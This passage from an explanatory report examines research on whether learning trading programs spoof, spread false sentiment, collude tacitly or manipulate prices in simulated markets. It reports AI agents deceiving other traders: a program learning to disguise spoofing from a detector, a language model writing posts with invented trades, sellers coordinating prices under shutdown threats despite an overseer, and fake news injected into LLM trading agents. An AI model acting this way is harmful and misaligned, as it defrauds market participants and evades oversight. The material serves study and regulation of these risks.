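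A weakness of the formula is that it discounts the reward for a suspicious profit but doesn't rule that profit out. If spoofing makes 150 times as much as an honest trade, the honest trade earns the higher reward only when Θ exceeds 0.993.

The recogniser was also trained on only one family of spoofers, all from the same simulation, and Byrd acknowledges that it can't discourage behaviour it doesn't recognise. One possible answer is to train the recogniser and the spoofer against each other. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) describes an experiment in which a program learned to disguise its spoofing as market making. The detector was learning too, and it eventually forced the program to become an honest market maker.

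### Ready-made manipulation and innocent-looking orders

Earlier work had built manipulation into the moves available to the trader. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, modelled a trader who wants to build up holdings of two futures contracts while prices are rising. The model is a small grid in which each square stands for a mix of holdings and each move buys or sells a contract. An obstacle on a square means that too few people are willing to trade. The trader has four honest moves, four manipulative versions of them, and the option of doing nothing. A manipulative move can shift the obstacle out of the way.

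When every move cost the same, spoofing was among the best choices in most squares. From one of them, the trader could reach its target in two moves by spoofing but needed four by trading honestly. Raising the cost of each manipulative move from 1 to 4.53, to represent fines, made honest moves the best choice everywhere. Making manipulation unreliable worked less well, since manipulation was among the best choices in some squares even when it succeeded only one time in ten.

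This result is evidence about a program's incentive to spoof, but hardly any evidence about whether it would discover spoofing by itself. The researchers gave the program spoofing as an available action and calculated its best moves from a complete description of the grid instead of letting it learn by trial and error. They also say that they chose a grid on which manipulation could be worthwhile, and that it might not emerge on others. Cartea (2020) similarly models an investor who is selling a holding and can spoof. That investor also spoofs less as the expected fine rises, and stops if it is high enough.

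In their later work, Cartea and colleagues removed the button. Their program is a market maker that can place a small or a large order on either side of the book, trade immediately, or wait. No single action is spoofing. It appears only as a sequence, when the program places a large order on one side and follows it with an order on the other. The program's reward at each step is

reward = change in wealth − c · q²

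where q is the number of shares it holds (or owes) and c sets how much it dislikes the risk of holding them.

Cisco shares illustrate why the sequence can be profitable. Suppose the program has shares to sell and the book is sell-heavy. According to the Nasdaq data, an offer at the best ask then has about a 0.9% chance of filling within a second, compared with 3.8% in a buy-heavy book. If the program offers its shares honestly for two seconds and the book stays sell-heavy, its total chance of a sale is just under 2%. If it instead places a large buy order in the first second to make the book buy-heavy, then offers its shares in the next second, its chance is 3.8%.

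The large order might fill, though, and leave the program with even more to sell. The higher a program's c, the less it will tolerate that risk and the less it will spoof. Wider spreads encourage spoofing because they increase the gain from waiting for a buyer instead of selling at once to the best bid.

From this, Cartea and colleagues derived a test that requires only the probabilities that orders will fill. The main conditions are that offers to sell are more likely to fill than offers to buy when the book is buy-heavy, and the reverse when it is sell-heavy. If the conditions hold, there is a range of c for which the best strategy includes spoofing, so any algorithm that finds that strategy will spoof. The stocks of Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla all met the conditions, whether the program acted every five seconds, every second or every half-second.

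Sometimes the program did better if its large order filled. It could buy cheaply with that order, then sell quickly into the demand the order had suggested. In the Amazon example that Cartea and colleagues examined, this was the only case in which the sequence was profitable. The 2023 paper counts it as spoofing, but *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2024) reserves the word for cases where the trader would prefer the large order not to fill. This is closer to the US definition, which depends on an intention to cancel.

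When two market makers that had each trained alone were in the same market, one often took advantage of a tilt that the other had created. When both started without shares, the total amount of spoofing went up.

The test covers far more algorithms than a simulation of one program could, but it makes spoofing look safer than it is. In the model, at most one unit of a false order can fill, however large the order is, so the $150 loss in the example above couldn't happen. The model also leaves out fines.

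The Nasdaq figures show how often orders filled when the book was tilted, presumably mostly by genuine orders, but the model treats a false order as having the same effect. Cartea and colleagues relaxed this assumption by letting the false order sometimes fail to tilt the book. For most of the stocks, the conditions could still hold if it failed between 20% and 50% of the time. For Cisco and Intel, the limit was between 4% and 20%, depending on how often the program acted.

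In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) trained a neural network on data from cryptocurrency exchanges to predict price movements from the size and position of new orders.

### Deception by words

A trader can also create false demand by talking. In a pump and dump, someone praises an asset they own and sells it to the people who believe them. Programs can learn to push up a price just by trading, which is the subject of *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026). In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), Byrd built a program that could both trade and set the tone of social-media posts.

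The program learned by a form of reinforcement learning that uses neural networks instead of a table, so it could choose any value within a range. About every 30 seconds it received its holdings and recent states of the order book, and chose two numbers. The first was how many shares to buy or sell, with a limit of 1,000 shares held or owed at any time. The second set the tone of a post, from −1 to 1. Software translated this number into a phrase such as "extremely negative" and passed it, with a list of recent orders, to a small language model, Meta's Llama 3.2, which wrote the post. The program's reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio. Its instructions did not mention influencing anyone, and it had no information about what the second number did.

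Only one trading program read its posts, and that program followed a fixed rule. About once a minute, the program took a random sample of recent posts, and another language model labelled each one positive, neutral or negative, with a confidence score. The program added up the scores for each label and traded in the direction of the label with the highest total. Two positive posts with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 would outweigh a negative one with 0.95. Most of the feed consisted of posts that Llama had written beforehand about real orders.

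Byrd replayed five days of Nasdaq orders for Apple, AMD, Amazon, Google, Intel, Nvidia, Palantir, Tesla and a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The program could only trade in 180 trials and could also post in another 180. Posting raised its average profit by 50%, from about $533 to $803. Profits rose for seven of the nine securities and fell for Google and Palantir. The reader's average loss grew by 14%.

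With the tone set very high, the language model Llama generated a post saying that Apple was about to have a "MAJOR MOONSHOT". Another post contained an accusation that other traders were running a pump and dump, and cited a sale of 10,000 shares that hadn't happened. The learning program had only picked a number for the tone, and Llama generated the persuasive language and the false claims.

Byrd takes the higher profit as evidence that the program learned to manipulate the reader. That evidence is weaker than a 50% gain suggests. The program made about $270 more per trial, but the reader lost only about $2.50 more. Nearly all the extra money must therefore have come from the replayed orders, which arrive as they did on the day no matter what anyone posts. The reader's trades might have moved the market enough for the program to get better prices from those orders. The extra profit might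 also have been luck, since results varied widely between trials. A rough calculation from Byrd's averages and spreads, which treats the trials as independent, gives a standard error of about $200 for the $270 difference.

The program was also trading in the same hour of data that it had trained on. In earlier tests without the reader, it averaged more than $500 in an hour it had seen, but only about $20 in a later half-hour it hadn't. This experiment therefore doesn't show whether posting would help on an unfamiliar day. A more direct test of deception would compare the tone of each post with the position the program held when it posted.

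Byrd returned to the subject in *The Accidental Pump and Dump: When Agentic AI Meets Autonomous Trading*, a paper for a conference on AI in finance held in Singapore in November 2025.

### The choice of actions and victims

Byrd's spoofing experiment gives the clearest evidence that the actions available to a program affect whether it learns to deceive. The restricted and unrestricted programs had the same goal and traded in the same market, but the restricted one, which could not leave an offer in the order book and then cancel it, never spoofed. This restriction would be a simple safeguard for a program that only invests for the long term, but it wouldn't work for a market maker, which has to cancel orders.

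But Byrd's design made spoofing easier for the unrestricted program to learn. Byrd fixed the size of its offers, from 750 to 2,500 shares, so it never had to learn that large offers work better as bait. One of its six actions cancelled an old offer and placed a new one, which is step 4 of the spoofing example. It could also reach the exchange in 33 billionths of a second, over 600 times faster than its quickest victim, which made it much easier to withdraw an offer before it filled. The program still put the sequence together by itself. The posting program had even less to learn, since its tone control was already connected to its victim.

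The deceived programs also couldn't learn from their losses. Byrd's fast traders followed a fixed rule, so they could lose three-quarters of a million dollars in a day and be deceived the same way the next day. A real firm would switch its program off, or at least stop relying on large orders as a signal. The program that read posts couldn't learn to discount them either. Byrd suggests replacing it with one that learns, to find out how much manipulation it would take before the program ignored the posts.

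The victims in *WolfSociety* (2026) are somewhat warier. These simulated traders have limited attention, trust some senders more than others, and receive private information about the asset. However, the researchers designed the manipulation schemes themselves, so the study doesn't test whether a program would discover them.

Cartea and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Williams and Skrzypacz in which spoofing persists in equilibrium, even though the other traders respond sensibly to the possibility of it. If most large orders are genuine, a trader who ignored them all could lose more by missing the information they carry than by sometimes being spoofed. Traders would give each large order less weight, so their losses would be far smaller than in Byrd's simulation, but they wouldn't disappear.

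Deceiving traders with false posts and news may become easier as more trading programs read text. *TradeTrap* (2025) tested trading agents built on language models by inserting invented crises and technological breakthroughs into their news feeds while leaving the real prices unchanged. The false stories led the agents to make aggressive trades that didn't match what the market was doing.

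## Can trading programs collude without agreeing to?

Informed traders can leave other people worse off without misleading anyone, by competing less with each other. In simulated markets, learning programs have done this without exchanging messages. Researchers disagree about whether to call it collusion, because many of the programs that earned cartel-like profits had just learned to trade cautiously and did nothing to deter each other from competing harder.

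### What two informed traders gain by holding back

Kyle's model of informed trading shows how much money is at stake. Let v be the gap between what a share is really worth and what everyone expected. Two informed traders know v and order x₁ and x₂ shares. Noise traders order u shares at random, which averages out at zero. The market maker sees only the total and sets the price, also measured from the expected value, at

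p = λ · (x₁ + x₂ + u)

Here λ (lambda) is the price impact of one share, so a high λ means an illiquid market. The first trader's profit is (v − p) · x₁, which averages

(v − λx₁ − λx₂) · x₁

Suppose λ stays the same whatever the traders do. If they compete, each picks its most profitable order given the other's. For the first trader, this is where the slope of its profit, v − 2λx₁ − λx₂, equals zero. The second trader's problem is identical, so both order the same amount x, and v − 3λx = 0 gives x = v/(3λ). Each earns (v − 2v/3) · v/(3λ) = v²/(9λ).

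A cartel would choose the total order X that maximises the joint profit, (v − λX) · X. The derivative, v − 2λX, is zero at X = v/(2λ), so each of the two members orders v/(4λ). Each earns (v − v/2) · v/(4λ) = v²/(8λ), which is 9/8 of the competitive profit.

For example, say the share is worth $1.20 more than expected and each share bought raises the price by a tenth of a cent. The average results are:

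| | A's order | B's order | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 400 | 400 | $0.80 | $160 | $160 |
| Cartel | 300 | 300 | $0.60 | $180 | $180 |
| A cheats on the cartel | 450 | 300 | $0.75 | $202.50 | $135 |

The last row shows why a cartel is hard to maintain. As long as B limits its order, A earns more by ordering 450 shares than by keeping to 300, and B has the same incentive.

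The market maker pays the cartel's extra $40. Noise traders don't, because their average loss depends only on λ and on how much they trade. But a market maker that keeps losing money will raise λ. If it raises λ just enough to break even, price impact is about 6% higher than under competition, and the noise traders pay for the cartel's gain instead. That gain also shrinks, from 12.5% to about 6%.

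The price also becomes less accurate. Under competition it moves two-thirds of the way to the share's true value on average, and under a cartel only half the way.

### Programs that punish a large price move

The idea that programs might learn such restraint by themselves comes from research on the prices of ordinary goods. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had Q-learning programs set prices for competing firms. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own. This is tacit collusion, which is restraint among competitors maintained by the threat of punishment, without any agreement.

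Collusion should be harder in a financial market, where a trader can't see its rivals' orders, only a price that noise traders also move. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether Q-learning programs could collude anyway.

Their market extends Kyle's. In the main experiments, it has two informed programs, noise traders, a market maker, and inattentive investors who ignore news about the asset. The inattentive investors buy when the price is below its long-run average and sell when it is above. They could be pension funds hedging a risk or individuals trading on price charts. The market maker tries both to price the asset accurately and to avoid building up a large position.

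Each period brings a new asset that pays out when the period ends, like an option on its last day. An informed program chooses its order size based on the asset's value and the previous period's value and price. There are 10 possible values, 31 possible prices and 15 possible order sizes, so its Q-table has 46,500 entries (10 × 10 × 31 × 15). Dou and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and continued every run until no program had changed its strategy for a million periods. The runs lasted between 20 million and about 50 billion periods.

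They scored the outcome by comparing the programs' average profit, π, with the profit under competition, π_N, and in a perfect cartel, π_M:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

A score of 0 means competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. In the example above, a profit of $175 would score 0.75.

When there was little noise trading, the programs scored about 0.75 on average, with profits about 10% above the competitive level. The score fell as noise trading increased, then rose again at very high levels, where the programs behaved quite differently from how they did at low levels.

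When noise was low, the programs learned a price-trigger strategy. They traded cautiously as long as the last price move was moderate for the size of the news. After a large move, they traded aggressively for a period or two before returning to caution. Economists described this strategy for human cartels in 1984. It works because an unexpectedly large price move suggests that somebody has ordered more than their share.

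In the example, the cartel's orders raise the price by 60 cents, and A's cheating raises it by 75 cents. Suppose the trigger lies between the two resulting prices and the news is the same size every period. A gains $22.50 from cheating but loses $20 in each period of ordinary competition that follows. With a discount factor of 0.95, the value in these experiments, one period of punishment costs A only $19, so it takes two periods, costing about $37, to deter it.

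To test whether the programs used a trigger, Dou and colleagues disturbed them after training. An unexpected noise order equal to 0.25% of a program's usual order had no effect. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off similarly aggressive trading in the next period, as expected from a threshold. When the researchers made one program order more than usual for one period, it gained and its rival lost. Both then traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' memory, Δ dropped to zero, which is strong evidence that the trigger produced the extra profit.

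Nothing in a Q-table represents a rival or a threat, so it isn't obvious how a program could learn to punish. Dou and colleagues attribute this learning to the order in which the table's entries change. Early in training the programs act mostly at random, and a large order does well against a random opponent. Both programs therefore switch to large orders. Prices then swing widely and profits fall to the competitive level, which lowers the entries for large orders.

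For situations where the last price move was moderate, the entries for large orders eventually fall below those for small orders, which the programs have hardly revised since the early phase. Both programs then switch to small orders after moderate moves, which keeps the next price move moderate too, and profits rise. After a large price move, however, a large order still has the highest entry. The program places one for that reason, though it looks like punishment.

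### Programs that learn to be timid

When there is a lot of noise, a program can infer little from the price about what the other program did, so the trigger stops working. Profits were still high because of a bias in how the programs learned.

Suppose a bold order earns 10 on average, a cautious one earns 9, and the table's entries match these averages. The learning weight α is 0.01, as in the main experiments, and later profits don't matter. One unlucky loss of 300 changes the bold entry to 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−300) = 6.9, which is below the cautious entry. Once its random trials have stopped, the program never places the bold order again, so the bold entry is never corrected. A lucky gain of 300 would raise the entry to 12.9, but the program would then keep placing bold orders, and their results would bring the entry back towards 10.

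A program therefore corrects for good luck but not for bad luck. This affects bold orders most, because a larger order loses more when noise traders push the price the wrong way. Dou and colleagues call this bias over-pruning. When both programs abandon bold orders, they compete less and both earn more, although neither is responding to the other.

They made one program order more in this market too. As before, it gained and its rival lost, but this time the rival did not respond. Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, an interview with Dou and Goldstein, calls the two routes "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". Dou says in the interview that they had expected the trigger strategy, but the learning bias surprised them.

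The trigger appeared only when noise was low and there were many inattentive investors. Without those investors, the market maker sets the price almost entirely from what it infers from the orders, so informed traders have to keep their orders small relative to the noise to avoid revealing what they know. The price then reflects mostly noise, however little noise there is, and traders can't use it to detect cheating. The learning bias appeared in all the other conditions.

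Who loses money also depends on how much noise there is. With little noise, the two programs earned an average of 54 each in the model's units, and the inattentive investors lost practically all of that 108. With a thousand times as much noise, the programs earned about the same, but the noise traders bore about 20 of the loss. With two and a half times as much noise again, the noise traders lost about 125 and the inattentive investors gained 16.

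These figures overstate what the restraint costs other traders, because the programs would have made most of this money even if they had competed. In the low-noise market, their profits were about 10% above the competitive level, so restraint accounts for roughly 10 of the 108.

Both routes reduced liquidity and made prices less accurate, as expected from the formulas above. In the low-noise market, Δ fell and both liquidity and price accuracy improved as the number of informed programs rose from four to nine.

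Market-making programs can have a similar learning problem. HEC Paris describes simulations in which they sometimes quoted investors almost twice the competitive price, even after about a million trades. They might need billions of trades to learn to compete properly, which is more than they would get in a changing market.

### Making one trader cheat

If timid programs and a real cartel can earn the same profits, a test for collusion has to measure something other than profits. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested whether several kinds of program enforce a cartel. They copied a running market together with its traders, forced one trader in the copy to cheat for one period, and compared its rival's behaviour in the copy and the original. Both used the same random draws, so any later difference came from the cheating, apart from some randomness in the language models'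 replies. They count a market as an enforced cartel only if cheating doesn't pay and the rival responds to it more strongly than a trader with no interest in punishment would.

They used Kyle's market and the pricing game that Calvano and colleagues had studied. In the pricing game, two firms set prices each period and customers tend to buy from the cheaper one. If the product costs $1 to make, competition leads to a price of about $1.47, and a monopolist would charge about $1.92. A firm that cares only about its current profit also lowers its price by roughly 30 to 45 cents for every dollar its rival cuts, so only a larger response counts as punishment.

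| Program and market | Before anyone cheats | Rival's response | Did cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners, trading | Orders 86% of the way to a cartel's | None | Yes |
| Q-learners, pricing | Profits 86% of the way to a cartel's | Cut price by 1.3 times as much | No |
| Language model trained against copies of itself, trading | 1.15 times competitive profit | None | Yes |
| Language model trained against a copycat, pricing | 1.50 times competitive profit | None | Yes |
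| Language model trained against a cheater, pricing | 1.49 times competitive profit | Matched the cut | No |
| GPT-5.2, prompted only, pricing | 1.14 times competitive profit | Matched the cut | Unclear |

The Q-learners enforced a cartel in the pricing game, as Calvano and colleagues had found, but not in the trading market. There, cheating earned an extra 23% of one period's competitive profit, and the rival never reacted. Programs that valued only their current profit, and so couldn't be deterred by punishment, traded even less. The reduced trading disappeared when programs also updated the entries for orders they hadn't placed, using what those orders would have earned. These results suggest that the learning bias caused the reduced trading.

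It doesn't count against the price-trigger result. Tran and Yu's trading market has no inattentive investors, and Dou and colleagues say triggers can't work without them. Cheating on the cartel in this market would also be very hard to detect, because it typically changes total orders by only about a quarter of the noise's standard deviation. When Tran and Yu cut the noise to a tenth, the rival responded, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable.

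### What the language models learned

Tran and Yu also trained small language models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The method samples several replies to the same situation and makes the more profitable ones more likely.

In the trading market, the smallest model, from the Qwen3 family, learned to order exactly v. In a market with a lot of noise, where a competitor would order about 1.4v and a cartel member about 1.06v, this earned as much as a cartel, so an observer who saw only that market might have reported one. The model also ordered v when it was the only informed trader. It learned the same habit in another run with half the noise, but a competitor there would order only about 0.71v, so the model looked far more aggressive than a competitor.

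In the pricing game, what the model learned depended on its training partner. When trained against copies of itself, it learned to ignore its rival and charge a fixed 50 cents above cost, close to the competitive price. When trained against a copycat that always charged the model's price from the previous period, it learned that undercutting was unprofitable and kept its price high. Two copies of the copycat-trained model both charged $2 when they played each other. But neither reacted to a 10% price cut, so either could have undercut the other at a profit.

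The third partner charged the monopoly price but cheated by cutting it 10% to 25% in about half of all periods. The model learned to match each cut. Two copies of this model also charged $2, but each matched the other's cuts, so a 10% cut lost money. The two pairs had nearly identical prices and profits, and only a forced cut could reveal that one pair was enforcing a cartel.

The enforcement was fragile. It appeared in four of nine training runs, and even in those runs, price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. Answering a cheater with a price war would have stopped the cheating for ten periods, which would have made up for the profit the model lost in the war. No model learned to start price wars unaided, because none tried it often enough. In each of the nine runs, the model started one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 replies to a cheat. Q-learners, which try every price at random,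 learned to do it in 49 of 50 runs, but with thirty times as much experience.

Most language-model agents in use today have had no such training in a market and act only on a prompt. None of the prompted models that Tran and Yu tested in the trading market punished cheating unless instructed to. They also earned competitive profits or less, so there was little collusion for punishment to protect. GPT-5.5, the newest of them, followed the competitive formula almost exactly.

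In the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 punished a price cut. It reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its replies. Some open-weight models also mentioned them, in up to 16% of replies, but never retaliated. An agent's stated reasons are therefore a poor indicator of whether it enforces a cartel.

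These results leave open whether language models can collude when they trade. The trained models were small, and Tran and Yu tested no agents with tools. Their test forces a trader to cheat for only one period, so it could miss a program that punishes only repeated cheating. The test also requires a copy of the market, which regulators don't have. Regulators would need the trading program itself and a realistic simulation to run it in.

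### Different causes, different remedies

Trading programs can earn high profits through punishment, a learning bias, or a habit that happens to suit one market. The traders on the other side may lose the same amount in each case. Goldstein argues that regulators should pay attention whatever the cause, because liquidity and price accuracy still suffer. But a remedy for one cause can be useless against another, or make it worse.

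A regulator might try to break up a price-trigger cartel by making prices noisier, for instance by publishing trades less promptly. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, extra noise weakens collusion through price triggers but strengthens the learning bias. Making the programs less patient also reduces collusion through triggers, but it has almost no effect on the bias.

Better learning can reduce collusion that comes from a learning bias. In the noisy market, Δ fell from between 0.8 and 0.9 at the highest α tested to between 0.1 and 0.2 at the lowest. With a low α, a program no longer gives up on a bold order after one unlucky loss. Training takes longer, but a firm has a good reason to pay for it, because a program with a low α earned more than an equal share of a perfect cartel's profit when its rival had a high α.

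Trading firms compete hard for this kind of advantage, which suggests that programs that trade timidly wouldn't stay profitable for long in a real market. Dou and colleagues are less optimistic because, when they let the programs learn their own α, the programs could settle on high values together. Both earned more when neither learned well. But these programs could choose only from the options the researchers gave them, while a real firm could replace its program with a better one, and new firms could enter the market.

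In the Wharton interview, Goldstein says that similar algorithms make collusion easier but aren't necessary for it, so a rule requiring firms to use different software might reduce the problem without removing it.

A habit such as always ordering v needs no competition remedy. The program's owner can find it by testing the program in markets with different amounts of noise, and would want to, because the habit loses money in some of them.

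### Sellers who can talk to each other

Language-model agents can also collude in the ordinary sense, by discussing it. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded lots of an unnamed metal for 30 rounds. A lot was worth $80 to each seller and $100 to each buyer, and nobody could trade more than one lot a round. The auction matched the highest bids with the lowest asks and set each price halfway between the two. The agents were prompted to maximise profit. In some sessions the sellers could also message each other, though the prompts didn't suggest using this to fix prices.

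GPT-4.1 sellers that could send messages coordinated more, according to another model that was used to assess their reasoning. Their asking prices stayed above $90 and grew more alike over time. Their average trade price was $90.52, compared with $87.71 for sellers that couldn't communicate, but their total profit was $451, compared with $613, though the profit ranges overlap. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that the communicating sellers sold a little over half as many lots. Their high prices presumably put buyers off, so the buyers missed trades they would have gained from.

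Pressure had a larger effect on prices. When the prompt included a message from the chief executive saying that sellers with poor margins would be "decommissioned", the average trade price rose to $96.26, though total profit was still only $378. When the researchers instead told sellers that an overseer was reading their messages and that they would lose their licence if they colluded, the average price fell to $86.24. With both messages, it was $96.16, so the overseer made almost no difference to sellers under pressure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers compromised more readily than GPT-4.1 sellers, and their average price was $88.63 compared with $91.44.

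The prices are weaker evidence of collusion than they seem. Agrawal and colleagues take $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the two valuations. But with five identical buyers and five identical sellers who each trade one lot, all ten could trade at any price from $80 to $100. An average of $90.52 could reflect tougher bargaining by the sellers. The coordination scores also rest on what the models wrote, which was a poor guide to behaviour in Tran and Yu's pricing game. The sellers did discuss prices without being told to, but the experiment didn't test whether any of them would punish another for undercutting the rest.

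### Is it just how markets work?

Fortune (2025) described Dou and colleagues' result as trading bots forming "price-fixing cartels". The columnist Aaron Brown objected to this kind of language in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025). Brown wrote that collusion means having a secret agreement, and that the researchers say there was no agreement, communication or intent. By that definition, what they found can't be collusion, and the programs are doing what traders ordinarily do.

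Part of this is clearly right. Every informed trader holds back to some extent. Even when they compete, the two traders in the example stop at 400 shares each, with the price only two-thirds of the way to the true value, because buying more would raise the price of every share they buy. It is also normal for a trader to order less after a bad experience.

Dou and colleagues define a collusive equilibrium by behaviour instead of intent. The traders must earn more than they would under competition, and each must be able to gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. In 2026, Goldstein explained why it makes sense to look past intent. Regulators look for communication because people find it hard to sustain collusion without it. If programs can reach the same result just by learning from past prices, there will be no communication to find, but the harm will remain. Dou and colleagues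 add that antitrust enforcement relies on evidence of communication, so it leaves this behaviour largely unaddressed.

Brown's objection is strongest against the learning bias, because those programs don't respond to each other at all and calling them a cartel suggests a relationship that doesn't exist. The objection is much weaker against the price-trigger strategy. Each program using that strategy gives up a profit it could take now, and if one stops holding back, both lose money for two periods. The extra profit also disappears if the programs can't remember the last price, whereas ordinary caution about price impact wouldn't depend on that memory.

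So far only simulations support the stronger case, and only in markets with little noise and many inattentive investors. Dou and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations as evidence that pricing algorithms can raise prices in real markets. However, petrol stations display their prices publicly, whereas informed traders can't see their rivals' orders.

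## Can programs learn to push a price up and sell at the top?

Buying raises a price and selling lowers it, so a trader who buys a block of shares and then sells it can normally expect to lose a little. But if the purchases raise the price more than the sales lower it, the trader makes money without knowing anything about the company, placing a false order or posting about it online. Learning programs have found ways to do this in simulated markets, both alone and in groups. Some move the price with their own trades alone, while others depend on momentum traders joining in.

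### Why a round trip normally loses money

Huberman and Stanzl's *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (2004) gives the standard definitions. A round-trip trade is a series of purchases and sales that add up to zero, and it is a price manipulation if its expected profit is positive. The definition doesn't require deception or intent, so it covers trades that a court might not regard as market manipulation. The trader in the paper has no opinion about what the asset is worth and has only studied how trades move its price.

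Ioanna-Yvonni Tsaknaki, Andrea Macrì and Fabrizio Lillo tested whether a program could learn to be such a trader in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* In their model, the trader buys v units at each step, or sells if v is negative. It pays the price from before the trade plus κv, so larger purchases cost more per unit. The trade then moves the price permanently by

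θ · |v|^δ

upwards for a purchase and downwards for a sale. Random movements that average zero come on top. Here θ sets the size of the permanent impact, δ sets its shape, and κ sets the extra cost of trading quickly.

If δ is 1, impact is linear, and twice the purchase moves the price twice as far. The price then depends only on how much the trader holds. With q units in hand, the trader has raised it by θq. The expected profit of a whole round trip is therefore

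−θ · Σqv − κ · Σv²

where q is the holding just before each trade. Each trade changes the square of the holding by (q + v)² − q² = 2qv + v². The trader starts and ends with nothing, so these changes add up to zero, which means that Σqv = −½Σv². Substituting this gives

expected profit = (θ/2 − κ) · Σv²

Whenever κ is greater than θ/2, every round trip loses money on average. This threshold is low, because a buyer who pays the average of the prices before and after its purchase has a κ of exactly θ/2. The pension fund in the first example paid 2.5 cents a share above the midpoint for a purchase that raised the midpoint by 2 cents, so its costs were well over the threshold.

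### Small purchases and large sales

If δ is less than 1, impact is concave, so doubling the size of a trade less than doubles its effect on the price. Buying in many small trades therefore raises the price more than selling the same amount in a few large trades lowers it.

For a trader who buys α units in each of the first n steps out of T, then sells everything in equal amounts over the rest, the expected profit is

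A · α^(1+δ) − B · α²

where

A = (nθ/2) · [(n + 1) − (T − n − 1) · (n/(T − n))^δ]

B = κ · [n + n²/(T − n)]

The first term is the gain from the lopsided price movements and the second is the cost of trading. Setting the derivative to zero gives the most profitable purchase size:

α = [(1 + δ)A / 2B]^(1/(1−δ))

Tsaknaki and colleagues used T = 21, δ = 0.1, θ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.0003. The best n turns out to be 18, for which A is 0.01495, B is 0.0378 and α is 0.184. The expected profit is 0.002316 − 0.001274, or about 0.00104. The trades behind it look like this, with prices measured from where they started:

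| | Buying | Selling |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trades | 18 | 3 |
| Units in each trade | 0.184 | 1.10 |
| Price change per trade | +0.000084 | −0.000101 |
| Total price change | +0.00152 | −0.00030 |
| Average price per unit | +0.000773 | +0.001088 |

Each purchase is one-sixth the size of each sale but moves the price 84% as far. The trader makes about 0.000315 per unit on 3.30 units.

If prices are in dollars and quantities in shares, the profit is about a tenth of a cent on a holding of 3.3 shares. With linear impact and the same costs, these trades would have lost money.

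A higher κ makes the best trades smaller but never eliminates the profit, because α² shrinks faster than α^1.1 as α gets smaller. This model leaves out the bid-ask spread, and at these trade sizes a spread of just over 0.0003 would be enough to eliminate the profit.

The price also ends 0.0012 higher than it began, although the trader owns nothing and there has been no news. A trader could push the price up indefinitely by repeating the round trip. Huberman and Stanzl proved more generally that if permanent impact doesn't change over time, it must be linear to rule out what they call quasi-arbitrage, a sequence of round trips whose expected profit grows without limit, even relative to its risk. The temporary cost doesn't have to be linear. In 2010, Jim Gatheral extended this work to continuous trading and to impact that fades. With fading impact, whether manipulation is possible depends on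 both the shape of the impact and how quickly it decays.

### A program that didn't know the formula

A market can allow a profitable round trip that no trader can find. Tsaknaki and colleagues gave a reinforcement-learning agent 500 practice runs in their simulated market. The agent's only inputs were its holding, the time step and the price. One neural network set the size of each trade, and another estimated the future reward from that trade.

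The rival method had a large advantage, since it knew the correct formulas and had to estimate only the three numbers in them. It did so from either 500 or 5,000 simulated orders that bought at a steady rate, then calculated the best round trip. The researchers tried both methods at three levels of volatility, meaning the typical size of the random price movement in each step. They based the highest level on Microsoft's share price in April 2018. The average profits per round trip were:

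| Method | Low volatility (0.002) | Medium (0.003) | High (0.0168) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent, 500 runs | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0011 |
| Rival, 500 orders | −0.107 | −0.256 | −0.594 |
| Rival, 5,000 orders | 0.0013 | 0.0001 | −0.408 |
| Best two-speed plan, true numbers known | 0.0013 | 0.0014 | 0.0032 |

At low and medium volatility, the learning agent made a small but statistically significant profit. The rival did better at low volatility, but only with ten times as much data. At medium volatility, the rival roughly broke even with 5,000 orders.

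The rival's large losses probably come from overconfidence in its estimates. When prices are noisy, those estimates can be far off, and if the rival underestimates the cost of trading, it will trade much too heavily. A sensible trader would allow for that uncertainty and start with small trades, so this comparison makes the learning agent look better than it should.

At high volatility, the only level taken from a real share, neither the agent's profit nor that of the two-speed plan was statistically different from zero. The plan's expected profit is the same at every volatility, but the random gains and losses on its holdings are much larger at this one. Distinguishing an average gain of 0.00104 from luck would take nearly 80,000 round trips. At the assumed 0.39 days each, that is more than a century of trading in one share, so the manipulation would be almost impossible to detect at this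 volatility, even for the trader doing it.

It is also doubtful how much of the strategy the agent discovered. It learned to buy for 20 steps and then sold everything at the last step, but the rules forced that final sale. The reward printed in the paper is

price · v − κv²

which pays the agent for buying, although a purchase costs money. When the researchers reversed the sign of the first term, the agent sold first and bought back at the end. Both directions are equally profitable in this model, so the reward determined the direction and the rules determined the ending.

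The agent did find a suitable trade size. It earned about 0.0005, which by the formula above is the most that anyone can earn on average by buying evenly for 20 steps and selling in one. It isn't clear how it reached this profit when it was trained on a reward that differs from profit. Retraining it with linear impact, where the best strategy is not to trade, would be a good test of whether it had learned to manipulate the price or merely to buy.

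### Letting others push the price

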